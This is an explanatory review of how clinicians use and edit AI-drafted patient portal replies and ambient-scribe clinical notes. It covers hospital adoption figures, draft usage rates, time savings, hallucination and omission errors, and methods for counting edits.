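# How clinicians edit AI-drafted patient messages and clinical notes

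## What is a drafted reply or note, and what does the clinician do with it?

Most hospitals and clinics keep patients' records in an electronic health record system. Most of these systems have a patient portal, a secure website or app where patients read test results, request refills and write to their care team. Health systems have begun to add language models to this software to draft replies to patients' messages and notes on their visits. When a patient writes through the portal, a model drafts a reply, which the clinician (a physician, nurse, pharmacist or other member of the care team) can use, change or ignore. During a visit, a tool called an ambient scribe records and transcribes the conversation, then uses a model to draft the clinical note, which sets out what the patient reported, what the clinician found, and what the clinician thinks and plans to do. Both remain drafts until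 a clinician sends the reply or signs the note.

### Why health systems adopted the tools

Both tools were introduced to reduce desk work. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that message volume had been rising for a decade when the COVID-19 pandemic pushed it 157% above its earlier level, and that it has stayed high since. Clinicians answer many of these messages in the evening. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 1,700 physicians in which messages asking for medical advice were associated with significantly more after-hours work. The studies in that review link burnout much more to the number of messages than to their tone.

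The case for scribes is similar, with the added argument that a doctor who doesn't have to type during a visit can look at the patient instead of a screen. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family physicians around Toronto in late 2024 who had used a scribe. Ten described listening better when they didn't have to type. One of them said, "I can't schmooze and type at the same time."

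These tools have spread quickly in the United States. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) draws on a national survey of 2,203 hospitals that ran from April to October 2025. Of these hospitals, 73% used AI for ambient documentation and 42% used it to generate portal messages. The share of hospitals using generative AI for any purpose rose from 32% a year earlier to 77% in 2025.

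Those are counts of hospitals, though, and a hospital is included whether five or five hundred of its doctors use the tool. Figures for individual physicians are lower. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, conducted in January and February, 28% of physicians used AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes, and 19% used it to draft portal replies. In Britain, 14% of the 1,003 general practitioners who answered the survey in *Ambient AI in primary care* were using an AI scribe in August 2025.

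Clinicians who have a scribe also don't necessarily use it all day. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026), which Cleveland Clinic staff wrote with their vendor, reports that more than 4,800 clinicians have used the tool at least once. Among those who had used it 50 times or more, it covered 70% of eligible visits. That looks like the high end. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* describes a comparison in which only 32% of more than 1,800 scribe users turned it on for more than half of their visits.

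Hospitals tend to get the two tools from different kinds of suppliers. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of hospitals that generate portal messages with AI rely solely on the company that supplies their record system, and just over half of the hospitals in their survey use Epic's. This probably explains why accounts of message drafting from California and the Netherlands describe nearly the same screen. More companies sell scribes, over 100 by some estimates. Epic joined them in 2026 with a built-in scribe that drafts the note and queues orders for the clinician. By August it was live in more than 70 specialties, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

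### From a patient's message to a sent reply

Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, describe the version Stanford tried in the summer of 2023. When a patient's message reached the clinic's inbox, the record system passed it to Epic, where a cheaper model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) sorted it into one of four categories: general questions, results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own prompt, the instructions and data a language model works from. The prompt included the patient's message, some fields from the chart such as name, age and allergies, and the last clinic note. A stronger model, GPT-4, then wrote the draft.

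The model therefore receives only part of the chart. It has no access to older notes or to phone calls that nobody wrote up. Other hospitals include slightly different information. At the Dutch academic hospital that Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, the prompt also drew on the medication list and future appointments. A team of medical and technical experts wrote the prompts, tested each version on at least 20 old messages per category, and kept the wording unchanged after launch. All 14 specialties got the same prompts, and the clinicians who received the drafts could not see the prompts.

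Some messages arrive without a draft. Stanford excluded messages in languages other than English, messages with attachments, and messages sent on the patient's behalf. Because of these exclusions and some technical failures, clinicians had a draft for 75% of the 12,844 messages they answered. At UC San Diego, a draft usually appeared in under a minute, and if none had arrived after four minutes, the system showed the physician the message without one, as Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) report in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*.

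The clinician then sees the patient's message and the draft together, with one button to start with the draft and another to start a blank reply. The first button opens the draft for editing, and the clinician can delete all of it. In the Dutch hospital, clinicians couldn't send a draft from that first screen. They had to open it first, and the hospital required them to review it before sending.

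### From a recorded visit to a signed note

*Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (Duggan et al., 2025) describes a pilot in which the clinician asked everyone in the room for permission to record, started the recording in a phone app, and then held the visit as usual. Draft sections of the note were usually ready less than a minute after the clinician stopped the recording. They covered the history, the physical examination, and the assessment and plan, which gives the clinician's diagnoses, reasoning and next steps.

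*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the steps that take place in that minute. The microphone turns sound into a digital signal. Speech-recognition software converts the signal into the most probable sequence of words, and further processing groups the words by speaker and labels the likely doctor and patient. A language model then writes the note using the transcript and instructions about format. In some products, the model may also receive information from the existing record.

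Each stage works only on what the previous stage passed on, so an early mistake carries through to later stages. If the software assigns a doctor's question to the patient, the question can end up in the note as something the patient reported. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of scribes in dentistry and general healthcare, describes an error at the transcription stage. A clinician dictated that a patient should wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day, and one system transcribed this as at least ten minutes. Nothing in that transcript would lead a language model to write a different figure. Speech-recognition systems also often drop or misread "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be the whole answer to a question in a medical interview.

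Some products put the draft in the record system, while others leave the clinician to copy and paste it. The clinician then reads it, corrects it by typing or sometimes by spoken instruction, adds what is missing, and signs. Some additions are things the clinician preferred not to say in front of the patient. One of the Toronto physicians waited until the patient had left, then typed an instruction to add that the patient had "very significant health anxiety".

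### Hallucination, omission and automation bias

A hallucination is content in a draft that has no basis in the visit, the message or the patient's record. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a note that documents an examination nobody performed. Someone reading such a note later would wrongly believe, for example, that a doctor had felt the patient's abdomen and found it normal.

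An omission is relevant information that the draft leaves out. For example, a patient mentions that she now gets breathless on the stairs, but the note covers only her knee and her blood pressure. Kuhn argues that omissions are harder to notice than false statements because there is no wrong sentence on the page for the reader to spot. To find an omission, the clinician has to remember the visit well enough to recognize what the draft left out.

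Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, so it is a fault in the checking rather than in the draft, as the previous two are. For example, a patient might deny chest pain, the draft might list it as a symptom, and the doctor, at the end of a full clinic, might read the smooth paragraph and sign it. Kuhn suggests, plausibly but without measuring it, that fluency contributes, since a note that reads as though a clinician wrote it may not prompt a second look.

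### Checking a note and checking a reply

A drafted note is based on a recorded visit, so a person with the recording could check the draft line by line and mark each statement as supported or unsupported. Some vendors make this easier. Topaz and colleagues point to Amazon's HealthScribe, which links the note to references in the transcript.

Clinicians often cannot check a draft against the original conversation. Products vary in whether they keep the audio and transcript, and O'Kane and colleagues prefer automatic deletion where appropriate. Keeping them creates a security risk. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* adds a legal risk, because a verbatim transcript that differs from the signed note could come up in a lawsuit. Without a recording, a clinician checks the draft against memory. Physicians in the Toronto study found this hard, and five of the 17 thought that using a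 scribe had weakened their recall of patients, perhaps because typing the note had helped them remember the visit. One physician who did not recognise a statement in a draft could not tell whether they had missed the patient saying it or the scribe had made it up, and said, "I guess it could be 50/50."

Even a perfect recording lacks what people in the room saw or thought but didn't say. Patients point and say "it hurts here", so some doctors now name the location aloud for the recording, as in "right there on your medial left knee". One physician talked with a woman who had metastatic cancer about weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure. They both knew about the cancer, but neither mentioned it, and it did not appear in the note. The same physician told another patient that she had a lump that needed further investigation, and afterwards wrote privately that the mass was large, fixed to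 the chest and concerning. The physician told Huang and colleagues, "I would never say that to her", so a draft that matched the recording word for word could still lack the most important finding of the visit.

A recording also doesn't establish how much a remark matters. Another of the Toronto doctors had a patient who mentioned heartburn in passing, and the draft listed it as the primary diagnosis. The patient had said the word, but the draft gave it too much weight, and only someone who knew what the visit was about could correct that. This problem is presumably worst in the assessment and plan, where so much of the content is the clinician's own reasoning.

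A drafted reply has no original to compare it with. The clinician can check some of its facts against the chart, such as an appointment date, a dose, or whether a result has come back. But most of a reply consists of what to tell the patient, and the clinician has to decide that before judging the draft. Tai-Seale and colleagues print a draft to a patient with elbow pain that raised the possibility of an X-ray or physical therapy, to be decided at the coming appointment. The physician instead wrote that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without a recent fall or blow, and asked the patient to come in for an examination first. The draft contained no false statement about the patient, but it didn't include the physician's view on X-rays for elbow pain.

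The Dutch example is an even closer call. A patient recovering from norovirus asked when to send in a stool sample. In the draft, the advice was to wait until three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician advised four weeks after the virus and added what would happen if the result was high. Perhaps three weeks would have been fine. Nobody could tell from a transcript which answer was right, and two competent doctors might well have sent different ones.

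Some sentences in a drafted reply are promises, which can't be judged accurate or inaccurate when the draft appears because that depends on what the clinician does after sending it. Another of the San Diego drafts, written in the doctor's voice, said that the doctor would review the patient's records and let the patient know whether more tests were needed. The physician did the review before replying and changed the sentence to say that no tests seemed necessary before the next appointment.

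This difference affects what a count of edits means. Doctors often correct a note because the draft didn't match the visit, but they may also be adding something that wasn't said aloud or changing a style they dislike. They may change a reply only because they would rather say something else. A doctor who sends a reply unchanged may have fully agreed with it or barely read it.

Health systems treat the clinician who sends or signs a draft as its author, however much or little the clinician edits it. Kuhn notes that clinicians remain responsible for the notes they sign, whether or not they use a scribe, though Topaz and colleagues write that the law on liability for an AI's errors is unresolved. Hospitals accept drafts that they know will sometimes be wrong because a responsible person is supposed to read each one first, so safety depends on that reading. At UC San Diego, replies that began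 from a draft included a default line telling the patient that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the named doctor. One of the drafts that Tai-Seale and colleagues reproduce already includes that line, before any doctor has edited it.

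## How often do clinicians use drafted replies, and do they save time?

Clinicians usually write their own reply even when they are shown a draft. In most of the live deployments with published figures, staff used between 12% and 38% of drafts, though one Dutch hospital reported 58%. Researchers who timed the work mostly found that drafts saved a few seconds per message or no time at all.

Most of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024. Epic announced its pilot of drafted replies in April 2023, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, a statement from the American Society of Nephrology. The pilots at Stanford and in San Diego, Colorado and the Netherlands all used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4, so a usage rate of 20% quoted today describes how often clinicians used drafts from an old model.

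### Usage rates in five deployments

Garcia and colleagues gave drafts to 162 Stanford clinicians in primary care and gastroenterology for five weeks and compared the results with an earlier five-week period. English, Laughlin and colleagues (2024), in *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*, followed nine Colorado clinics and revised the prompts in response to feedback. Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, reviewed past record-system logs of 75 health professionals in New York City. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) describes a year-long pilot in 13 outpatient specialties, also using GPT-4. The Dutch study followed 100 clinicians, who had to complete an online course before they got access.

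| Deployment | Dates | Staff with drafts | Usage rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | July–August 2023 | 162 | 20% | Replies with a draft available, averaged over clinicians |
| 13 specialties | August 2023–July 2024 | 323 | 38% | Generated drafts, as a mean rate |
| Colorado | September 2023–March 2024 | 166 | 12% | All drafts generated |
| New York | October 2023–August 2024 | 75 | 19.4% | Cases where staff saw a draft |
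| Netherlands | March–June 2024 | 100 | 58% | Replies sent |

These percentages don't give a fair ranking of the hospitals, because they have different denominators. Suppose patients send a clinic 1,000 messages in a month, and the model drafts replies to 750 of them. Staff answer 400 messages, 300 of which have a draft, and they start 60 of those replies from the draft. The clinic's usage rate is then 8% of all drafts, 15% of all replies, or 20% of replies to messages that had a draft.

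| Divide the 60 drafts used by | Usage rate |
|---|---|
| All messages (1,000) | 6% |
| All drafts generated (750) | 8% |
| All replies (400) | 15% |
| Replies with a draft (300) | 20% |

Averaging each clinician's rate can change the figure again. Suppose a pharmacist wrote 20 of the 300 replies and started 12 of them from the draft (60%), while a physician wrote the other 280 and started 48 from the draft (17%). The average of the two rates is about 39%, although the clinic used only 60 of the 300 drafts, or 20%.

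Both effects appear in the Stanford figures. The 20% is an average of each clinician's own rate. Over the five weeks, the average clinician sent 79.3 replies, had a draft for 59.4 of them and started 8.6 from the draft, which is 14% of replies with a draft and 11% of all replies. The gastroenterology physicians and advanced practitioners had an average rate of 24%, but the average member of that group used only about one draft over the five weeks.

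Colorado's 12% is the lowest figure in the table, but New York's rate may be lower when calculated the same way. Colorado's figure is a share of all the drafts the model produced, presumably including drafts for messages that nobody answered. In New York the model also drafted a reply to every message, and 80% of those messages got no reply. If New York's 19.4% is a share of replies, as it seems to be, staff there used only about 4% of all drafts.

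Clinicians who click the draft button may also send the patient little of the draft. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suspected that some Dutch clinicians had opened a draft by accident and then deleted nearly all of it. Of the 919 replies in the study, 529 (58%) began from a draft, but only 227 (25%) had a word match of 10% or more with the draft. This cutoff may be too strict, since the replies below it still had a median match of 58% on the study's other measure of overlap. The Dutch usage rate is therefore between 25% and 58%, depending on how much of a draft must remain for it to count as used.

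### Why most drafts go unused

Many messages don't need an answer, or need one from somebody else. In a system like New York's, even a message like "thanks, that makes sense" gets a draft, which the clinician then has to skip. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* suggests that these unneeded drafts put clinicians off, and recommends drafting only for messages where a draft is likely to help.

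Drafts also often lack the information that would make them useful. In Colorado, a patient described a thin yellowish liquid trickling from one nostril. The draft raised the possibility of a leak of cerebrospinal fluid, the fluid around the brain, and urged an appointment as soon as possible. English and colleagues thought this might have suited a neurosurgery clinic but wasn't relevant in the clinic that received it, and the model had no way to identify the type of clinic. To comply with European rules on medical devices, the Dutch hospital instructed the model not to give medical advice, although many of the patients were asking for it.

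*Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much better drafts could be. It compared Epic's drafts with those from two systems that Mayo Clinic manages itself, one using GPT-4.1 and the other Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drafts answered 51 messages that patients had sent to the clinic's radiation oncology department in early 2026, all of which called for some clinical judgment. The clinic's systems could search the hospital's full record and the department's own treatment database, while Epic's model worked from the vendor's prompt and selected items from the chart. Six clinicians rated the drafts without knowing which system wrote them. Epic's averaged 2.95 out of 5, and the others averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians judged that about 28% of Epic's drafts needed no editing, compared with about 70% of those from the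 other two systems.

The harder the raters found a message, the less complete Epic's draft tended to be, while the completeness of the other drafts barely changed. This suggests that access to the record matters a lot, although differences between the models may also have contributed. Both of Mayo's models were at least a generation old when the paper came out, so low usage in 2023 is weak evidence of what clinicians would do with a good current system. But the study is limited as a forecast because Mayo's own staff ran it, the sample was small, and raters who say a draft needs no editing won't necessarily use it when they're busy.

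Length and tone also matter, and preferences differ. In New York, physicians tended to use short, neutral drafts, and support staff were more open to warmer ones. Some San Diego physicians disliked an "overly nice" tone or complained that the drafts kept recommending appointments.

Rewriting the prompts can increase usage, but the evidence is mixed. In New York, usage rose from 12% to 20% over ten months as the prompts improved, particularly among physicians. There was no comparison group, so some of the rise may simply be people getting used to the tool. Hu and colleagues summarize another GPT-4 deployment (Afshar and colleagues, 2024), in which 27 physicians gave fewer thumbs-down ratings after a prompt revision but didn't use the drafts any more often. Usage there was 17.5% overall. It reached 35.8% in a follow-up period, when 17 nurses had joined, so the change in who received the drafts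 may have mattered more than the new prompt. Staff there sent only 2.6% of the drafts with minimal or no edits.

### Differences between roles

Nurses sometimes use drafts less than physicians do. At Stanford, clinical pharmacists in primary care had the highest usage rate, at 44%, and nurses in the same division had the lowest, at 11%. Gastroenterology nurses had a rate of 29%. There were only ten of them, but they answered so many messages that they accounted for about a third of all the drafts used in the Stanford pilot. In the 13-specialty pilot, clinicians used drafts more than scheduling staff did, 43% versus 33%.

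Staff opinions vary just as much. Garcia et al. and English et al. both asked staff how likely they were to recommend the tool, then subtracted the percentage of detractors (scores of 0 to 6 out of 10) from the percentage of enthusiasts (9 or 10). In Colorado, the result was +58 among nurses and −43 among physicians and advanced practitioners. At Stanford, it was +50 among gastroenterology nurses and −60 among primary care nurses. These groups are tiny, with 12 nurses in the Colorado survey and five primary care nurses in Stanford's, so two or three people could change the scores substantially.

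English and colleagues offer the sensible explanation that each group receives different messages. Physicians may get the complicated ones that the model handles worst. Medical assistants may regard anything clinical as outside their job, however well the model has answered it. Nurses are in between, and three-quarters of those in Colorado said that drafts let them deal with more messages without forwarding them to a physician. The same reasoning would explain Stanford's pharmacists if they mostly get questions about medications, because the model is more likely to receive the part of the chart that contains the relevant facts.

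If this is right, a usage rate for "clinicians" mostly reflects how a clinic divides inbox messages among its staff. A health system could raise the rate without improving the drafts, by sending them only to people who like them.

### Selection or neglect?

A low usage rate could mean that clinicians read the drafts and use only the good ones, or that they've stopped reading them. It's hard to tell which from click counts. A better model would help clinicians who read the drafts and reject them, but not those who ignore them.

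There is some evidence that clinicians choose drafts selectively. Staff in New York were more likely to use drafts that were shorter, more readable and more informative, which suggests they read at least some of them. A usage rate around 20% also looks reasonable given the Mayo ratings, in which only 28% of Epic's drafts for fairly difficult messages needed no editing. A clinician who used only those drafts would have a rate close to the published ones. This comparison is rough because it combines different hospitals and years, and it doesn't show that clinicians chose the right drafts.

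Other figures seem to reflect clinicians' habits more than the quality of the drafts. Usage rates at Stanford varied widely among clinicians, with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Some of that variation is noise from people who sent very few replies, and some comes from differences in role. But usage among primary care physicians and advanced practitioners, who presumably receive fairly similar messages, also varied by more than their average rate of 15%. It seems unlikely that the model wrote good drafts for some of them and bad drafts for others.

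Dutch clinicians who chose a blank reply typically started writing 34 seconds after last opening the message, compared with 53 seconds for those who kept a substantial part of the draft. Perhaps the first group saw at a glance that the draft was no use, or perhaps they had decided to write their own reply before looking at it. To find out, researchers would have to grade the drafts that clinicians ignored and see whether they were worse than the ones clinicians used.

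A high rate of use wouldn't be reassuring by itself, because some drafts could harm a patient if a clinician sent them unedited. A hospital that wants its staff to use more drafts should first find out which ones they are rejecting.

### Time spent reading and writing

Tai-Seale and colleagues ran the only randomized study in this group, in San Diego. In the summer of 2023, they recruited 52 primary care physicians and randomly assigned 25 to get drafts immediately and 27 to get them three weeks later. Another 70 physicians in the same departments, who hadn't volunteered, served as an extra comparison group. The researchers used the record system's logs to time 10,679 replies.

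Access to drafts led physicians to spend 21.8% more time reading before they began a reply and made their replies 17.9% longer. The time from starting a reply to sending it fell by 5.9%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 16.6% fall to a 6.2% rise, so the fall could easily be due to chance. Before the trial, physicians in the immediate group took a median of 26 seconds to read a message and 70 seconds to reply. At those speeds, physicians would spend about six more seconds reading and four fewer writing per message.

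These estimates cover every reply the physicians sent, including the ones they wrote from scratch. As Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues point out, the San Diego study doesn't report how often physicians used the drafts. If they used only a few, a real saving on those few might not show up in the average. Stanford's before-and-after comparison also covers every reply and had a similar result. The average time from opening a message to sending the reply was 260 seconds before the pilot and 268 seconds during it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

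The Dutch study separates the replies by how they began:

| | Blank reply | Draft, 10% or more kept |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, before starting the reply | 34 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Writing | 88 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Total | 157 seconds | 153 seconds |

Clinicians who used the draft wrote faster, but reading it took up the time they saved. Those who opened a draft and then discarded most of it did worst, spending 100 seconds writing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) similarly warns that heavy editing can take longer than starting from scratch.

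Two American deployments found time savings. In New York, replies that began from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, about 7% less than the 355 seconds for replies written from scratch. In the 13-specialty pilot, using a draft saved 13 seconds on average, but support staff saved 23 seconds and clinicians only 3.

The New York saving of 24 seconds applies only to replies that used a draft. At a usage rate of 19.4%, it averages less than five seconds per reply overall. If looking past an unwanted draft adds six seconds to each of the other replies, the tool saves no time, even before counting drafts for messages that nobody answered. Mandal and colleagues couldn't tell whether staff read the drafts they didn't use. But they estimated that reviewing a draft adds 135% to the time spent reading the patient's message alone, according to a passage quoted in TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal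 messages save 7% on response times*.

*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of how physicians changed drafted messages and how long this took. Messages that interpreted clinical information took the most time each, but scheduling edits took the most time in total because there were so many. Giving the model access to open appointment slots might therefore save more time than making it better at medicine.

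### Faster replies and slower inboxes at Columbia

In studies that compare replies written from drafts with replies written from scratch, clinicians choose when to use a draft. They probably do so more often for simple messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway. Some of the apparent time saving in New York and the 13-specialty pilot may therefore be due to simpler messages rather than the drafts.

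In the largest study so far, the two kinds of comparison gave opposite results. Columbia University Irving Medical Center introduced Epic's drafts across the whole organization in December 2024. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) reports an analysis of 983,154 first responses that 1,542 clinicians sent to 272,091 patients between March 2023 and May 2025. Turnaround time was 29.5% shorter for replies that clinicians wrote with a draft, but the tool's introduction was associated with an 8.6% increase in overall turnaround time.

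Drafts may speed up the replies that use them and slow down everything else, because clinicians have more to read. It is also possible that the tool has little effect either way, and that clinicians use drafts for their easiest messages while turnaround got longer after December 2024 for some other reason, such as more messages or fewer staff. The study can't rule this out because it was observational and covered a single medical center. The 29.5% is also far larger than the savings elsewhere. Turnaround at Columbia probably includes the hours a message waits in the inbox, so the figure could partly reflect clinicians getting to a message sooner when they see a usable draft attached. Patients would benefit from that even if it saved clinicians no work.

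Drafts have not clearly reduced the evening work that portal messages cause, although hospitals had hoped they would. At Columbia, the share of replies that clinicians sent after hours changed by a statistically insignificant 0.61 percentage points. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) also reports no drop in after-hours work.

That flat average combines two opposite changes. Using a draft reduced the chance of an after-hours reply by 3.67 percentage points when a patient asked about a test result during the day, but raised it by 4.52 points when a message arrived outside working hours. Yesil suggests that a ready-made draft makes it easier for a doctor to answer from home. That is plausible, but doctors who were already working in the evening may also have been more willing to use a draft. The after-hours results changed with the definition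 of working hours, so they need replication before a hospital bases a policy on them.

### Relief without saved time

Clinicians often say the drafts help even when the logs show no time saved. At Stanford, 73 of the 162 clinicians filled in surveys before and after the pilot. Their score for the mental load of inbox work fell from 61 to 47 on a scale of 0 to 100, and their work exhaustion score fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale of 0 to 4. After five weeks, they believed about as strongly as before the pilot that the tool would save them time, although the timing data for the pilot as a whole showed no time saved.

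Some of this relief is probably real. Logs record how long a task takes but not how tiring it is, and correcting a passable paragraph can be easier than writing one from scratch. UC San Diego's *Study Reveals AI Enhances Physician Patient Communication* gives this explanation for the physicians there, who could edit an empathetic draft instead of composing one. One of them liked the tone because "it makes me feel better sending it". Clinicians may also notice the reduced typing more than the few extra seconds they spend reading each message.

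With drafts, clinicians also sent longer replies in the same amount of time. In the Dutch study, replies that started from a draft averaged about 54 words, and replies written from scratch averaged about 34. The extra length helps a doctor who wanted to send a longer, kinder message but couldn't face typing it, even though it saves no time. If 34 words were enough, the extra words only give the patient more to read. Neither patients nor clinicians were asked which length they preferred.

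The drafts probably did not cause all of the 14-point fall in mental load in Stanford's pilot, because the average clinician used fewer than nine of them in five weeks. The pilot had no comparison group, and fewer than half the participants answered both surveys. Those who answered may have been the ones who liked the tool. Some of the improvement could have come from enthusiasm for a new project or a quieter few weeks in the clinic.

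Surveys suggest that more clinicians think drafted replies could reduce mental effort than think they could save time. In a primary care deployment (Yan and colleagues, 2024), 40 of the 69 clinicians with access to drafts answered a survey. Of these, 72% thought the tool could reduce their cognitive load, and 41% thought it could reduce the time they spent in the inbox.

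## How much of a drafted note do clinicians change before signing?

Clinicians ignore most drafted replies, but when they use a drafted note, they usually keep most of it. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that physicians in a pilot at the University of California, Davis changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of notes unchanged.

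As with replies, a lack of edits doesn't show how carefully the clinician read the draft. Counting words also gives every word the same weight, so a short correction that protects a patient can score lower than a longer change of style.

### Counting changed words

To measure editing, a program compares the draft and the signed note word by word and looks for the smallest set of insertions and deletions that turns the draft into the signed note. It records a deletion and an insertion in the same place as a replacement. If the draft has "metoprolol 50 mg daily" and the doctor signs "metoprolol 25 mg twice daily", the program finds one replacement (25 for 50) and one insertion ("twice").

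In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted clinicians' changes to 314 drafted sections from 200 edited notes at UC Irvine. They found 855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions, an average of just under six changes per section, although one change can cover several words.

At UC Davis, the scribe's vendor calculated the figures with this formula:

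Share retained = 1 − (words added, replaced or deleted ÷ words in the final note)

The percentage changed is 100% minus the percentage retained, so a note with 91% retained has 9% changed. The table below applies the formula to four ways of editing a 100-word draft. The last column gives a simpler measure, the share of the draft's words that remain after editing.

| Edit to a 100-word draft | Words in final note | Share retained (vendor formula) | Draft words kept |
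|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one wrong dose | 100 | 99% | 99% |
| Rephrase 20 words, same meaning | 100 | 80% | 80% |
| Add 100 words of reasoning | 200 | 50% | 100% |
| Delete 60 words | 40 | −50% | 40% |

UC Davis physicians rated an improper dose in the plan 4 out of 5 for its potential to harm a patient. Correcting the dose may change only 1% of a short note, while harmless rephrasing may change 20%. A hospital that looked for dangerous drafts by starting with the most heavily edited ones would therefore find the rephrased note first.

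Heavy deletion can push the score above 100%. If a doctor cuts 60 words from a 100-word draft, the formula divides the 60 deletions by the 40 remaining words, so the note is scored as 150% changed and −50% retained. The highest value Taylor and colleagues report is exactly 100%, so perhaps the vendor caps the score. Moving text also inflates the count. Moving a ten-word sentence to another paragraph normally counts as ten deletions and ten insertions, or 20% of a 100-word note.

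The share of draft words kept can't fall below zero, but it ignores additions. If a draft leaves out the doctor's reasoning and the doctor types 100 words to supply it without deleting anything, the share is still 100%.

Some researchers compare whole sentences instead. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, matched each drafted sentence at UC Irvine with the most similar sentence in the final note. They counted pairs with a similarity score of at least 97 as unchanged and pairs that scored from 75 to 97 as replaced. Drafted sentences without a match counted as dropped, and final sentences without a match counted as new. Across 62,811 note sections, clinicians dropped 216,199 sentences, added 165,939 and replaced 52,542, which averages about 3.4 dropped, 2.6 added and 0.8 replaced per section.

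The cutoff is part of the reason these figures make editing look more like rewriting than correcting. If a doctor rewords a sentence enough that it scores 74, it counts as one dropped sentence and one new one. The exclusions could also hide some of the heaviest editing. The researchers excluded more than a third of the original 98,311 sections, either because the final text was empty or because the clinician's specialty was missing. Some of the empty ones were presumably drafts that a clinician had thrown away.

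Counting edits by their purpose is more promising than counting changed words. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) defines an "atomic edit" as the smallest change to the text that has a single purpose. If a doctor changes "left knee" to "right knee" in four places, that is one atomic edit. GPT-4o, a language model, compares the draft with the edited version, separates the edits and labels each one, for example as a factual error or an omission. A corrected dose and a reworded sentence each count once, under different labels. However, the doctor's purpose has to be inferred from the text alone. If a doctor adds "likely" before a diagnosis, the draft may have misreported what the doctor said, or the doctor may have become less sure since the visit.

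### The UC Davis pilot

The UC Davis pilot measured editing and also asked physicians about errors. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe to produce 7,545 notes. Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply edit figures for only 960 individual notes (12.7%), and 935 of those came from family practice or internal medicine.

Half of the 960 notes had between 2.5% and 21.9% of their words changed. Physicians varied much more widely, from one who changed 1.9% of the words in an average note to another who changed 69.3%. Specialty may explain part of the gap, since the median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine). But only three otolaryngologists took part, and the vendor had edit figures for just 21 of their notes, so the higher otolaryngology figure could equally reflect the habits of one or two people.

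The pilot also asked each physician to rate 20 drafts from their own visits. Most rated fewer, and the total came to 356. The physicians reported:

| Problem in the draft | Share of 356 rated drafts |
|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% |
| Hallucination | 11.5% |
| Something said in the visit but wrongly included or attributed | 9.3% |
| Bias | 1.1% |
| Any error rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for potential harm | 5.3% |

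These ratings leave out any errors the physicians missed. The physicians were also looking for errors when they filled in the form, so they may have been more careful than usual.

Taylor and colleagues don't report whether the notes with errors were the ones that physicians edited. This is the most important missing result, because the same totals could come from a safe clinic or an unsafe one. If physicians were equally likely to leave a note unedited whether or not it contained errors, about 0.8% of drafts (14.9% of 5.3%), or roughly 60 of the 7,545, would be both seriously wrong and unedited. If physicians corrected every serious error, there would be no such drafts. An edited note could also still contain its most serious error if the physician changed something else.

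Heavy editing may not be a sign that a draft contains serious errors. The otolaryngologists gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated, although they changed about a third of the words in a typical note. Family doctors changed far less, but some of their drafts scored as low as 1.8 out of 4. The samples are small, and the rated notes may not be the same ones whose edits were measured. Still, the otolaryngologists were probably rewriting drafts they considered safe to suit their specialty or their own style.

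### Estimates from clinicians in Hawaii

Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, asked clinicians to estimate how much editing their drafts needed, but did not measure the edits. Seventy-nine clinicians in one Hawaiian medical group used Abridge's scribe for three months, wrote more than 25,600 notes with it, and rated 494 of them. They judged that 83.6% of the rated notes needed changes to less than a quarter of the text, including 21.1% that needed none. Only 2.6% needed changes to three-quarters or more.

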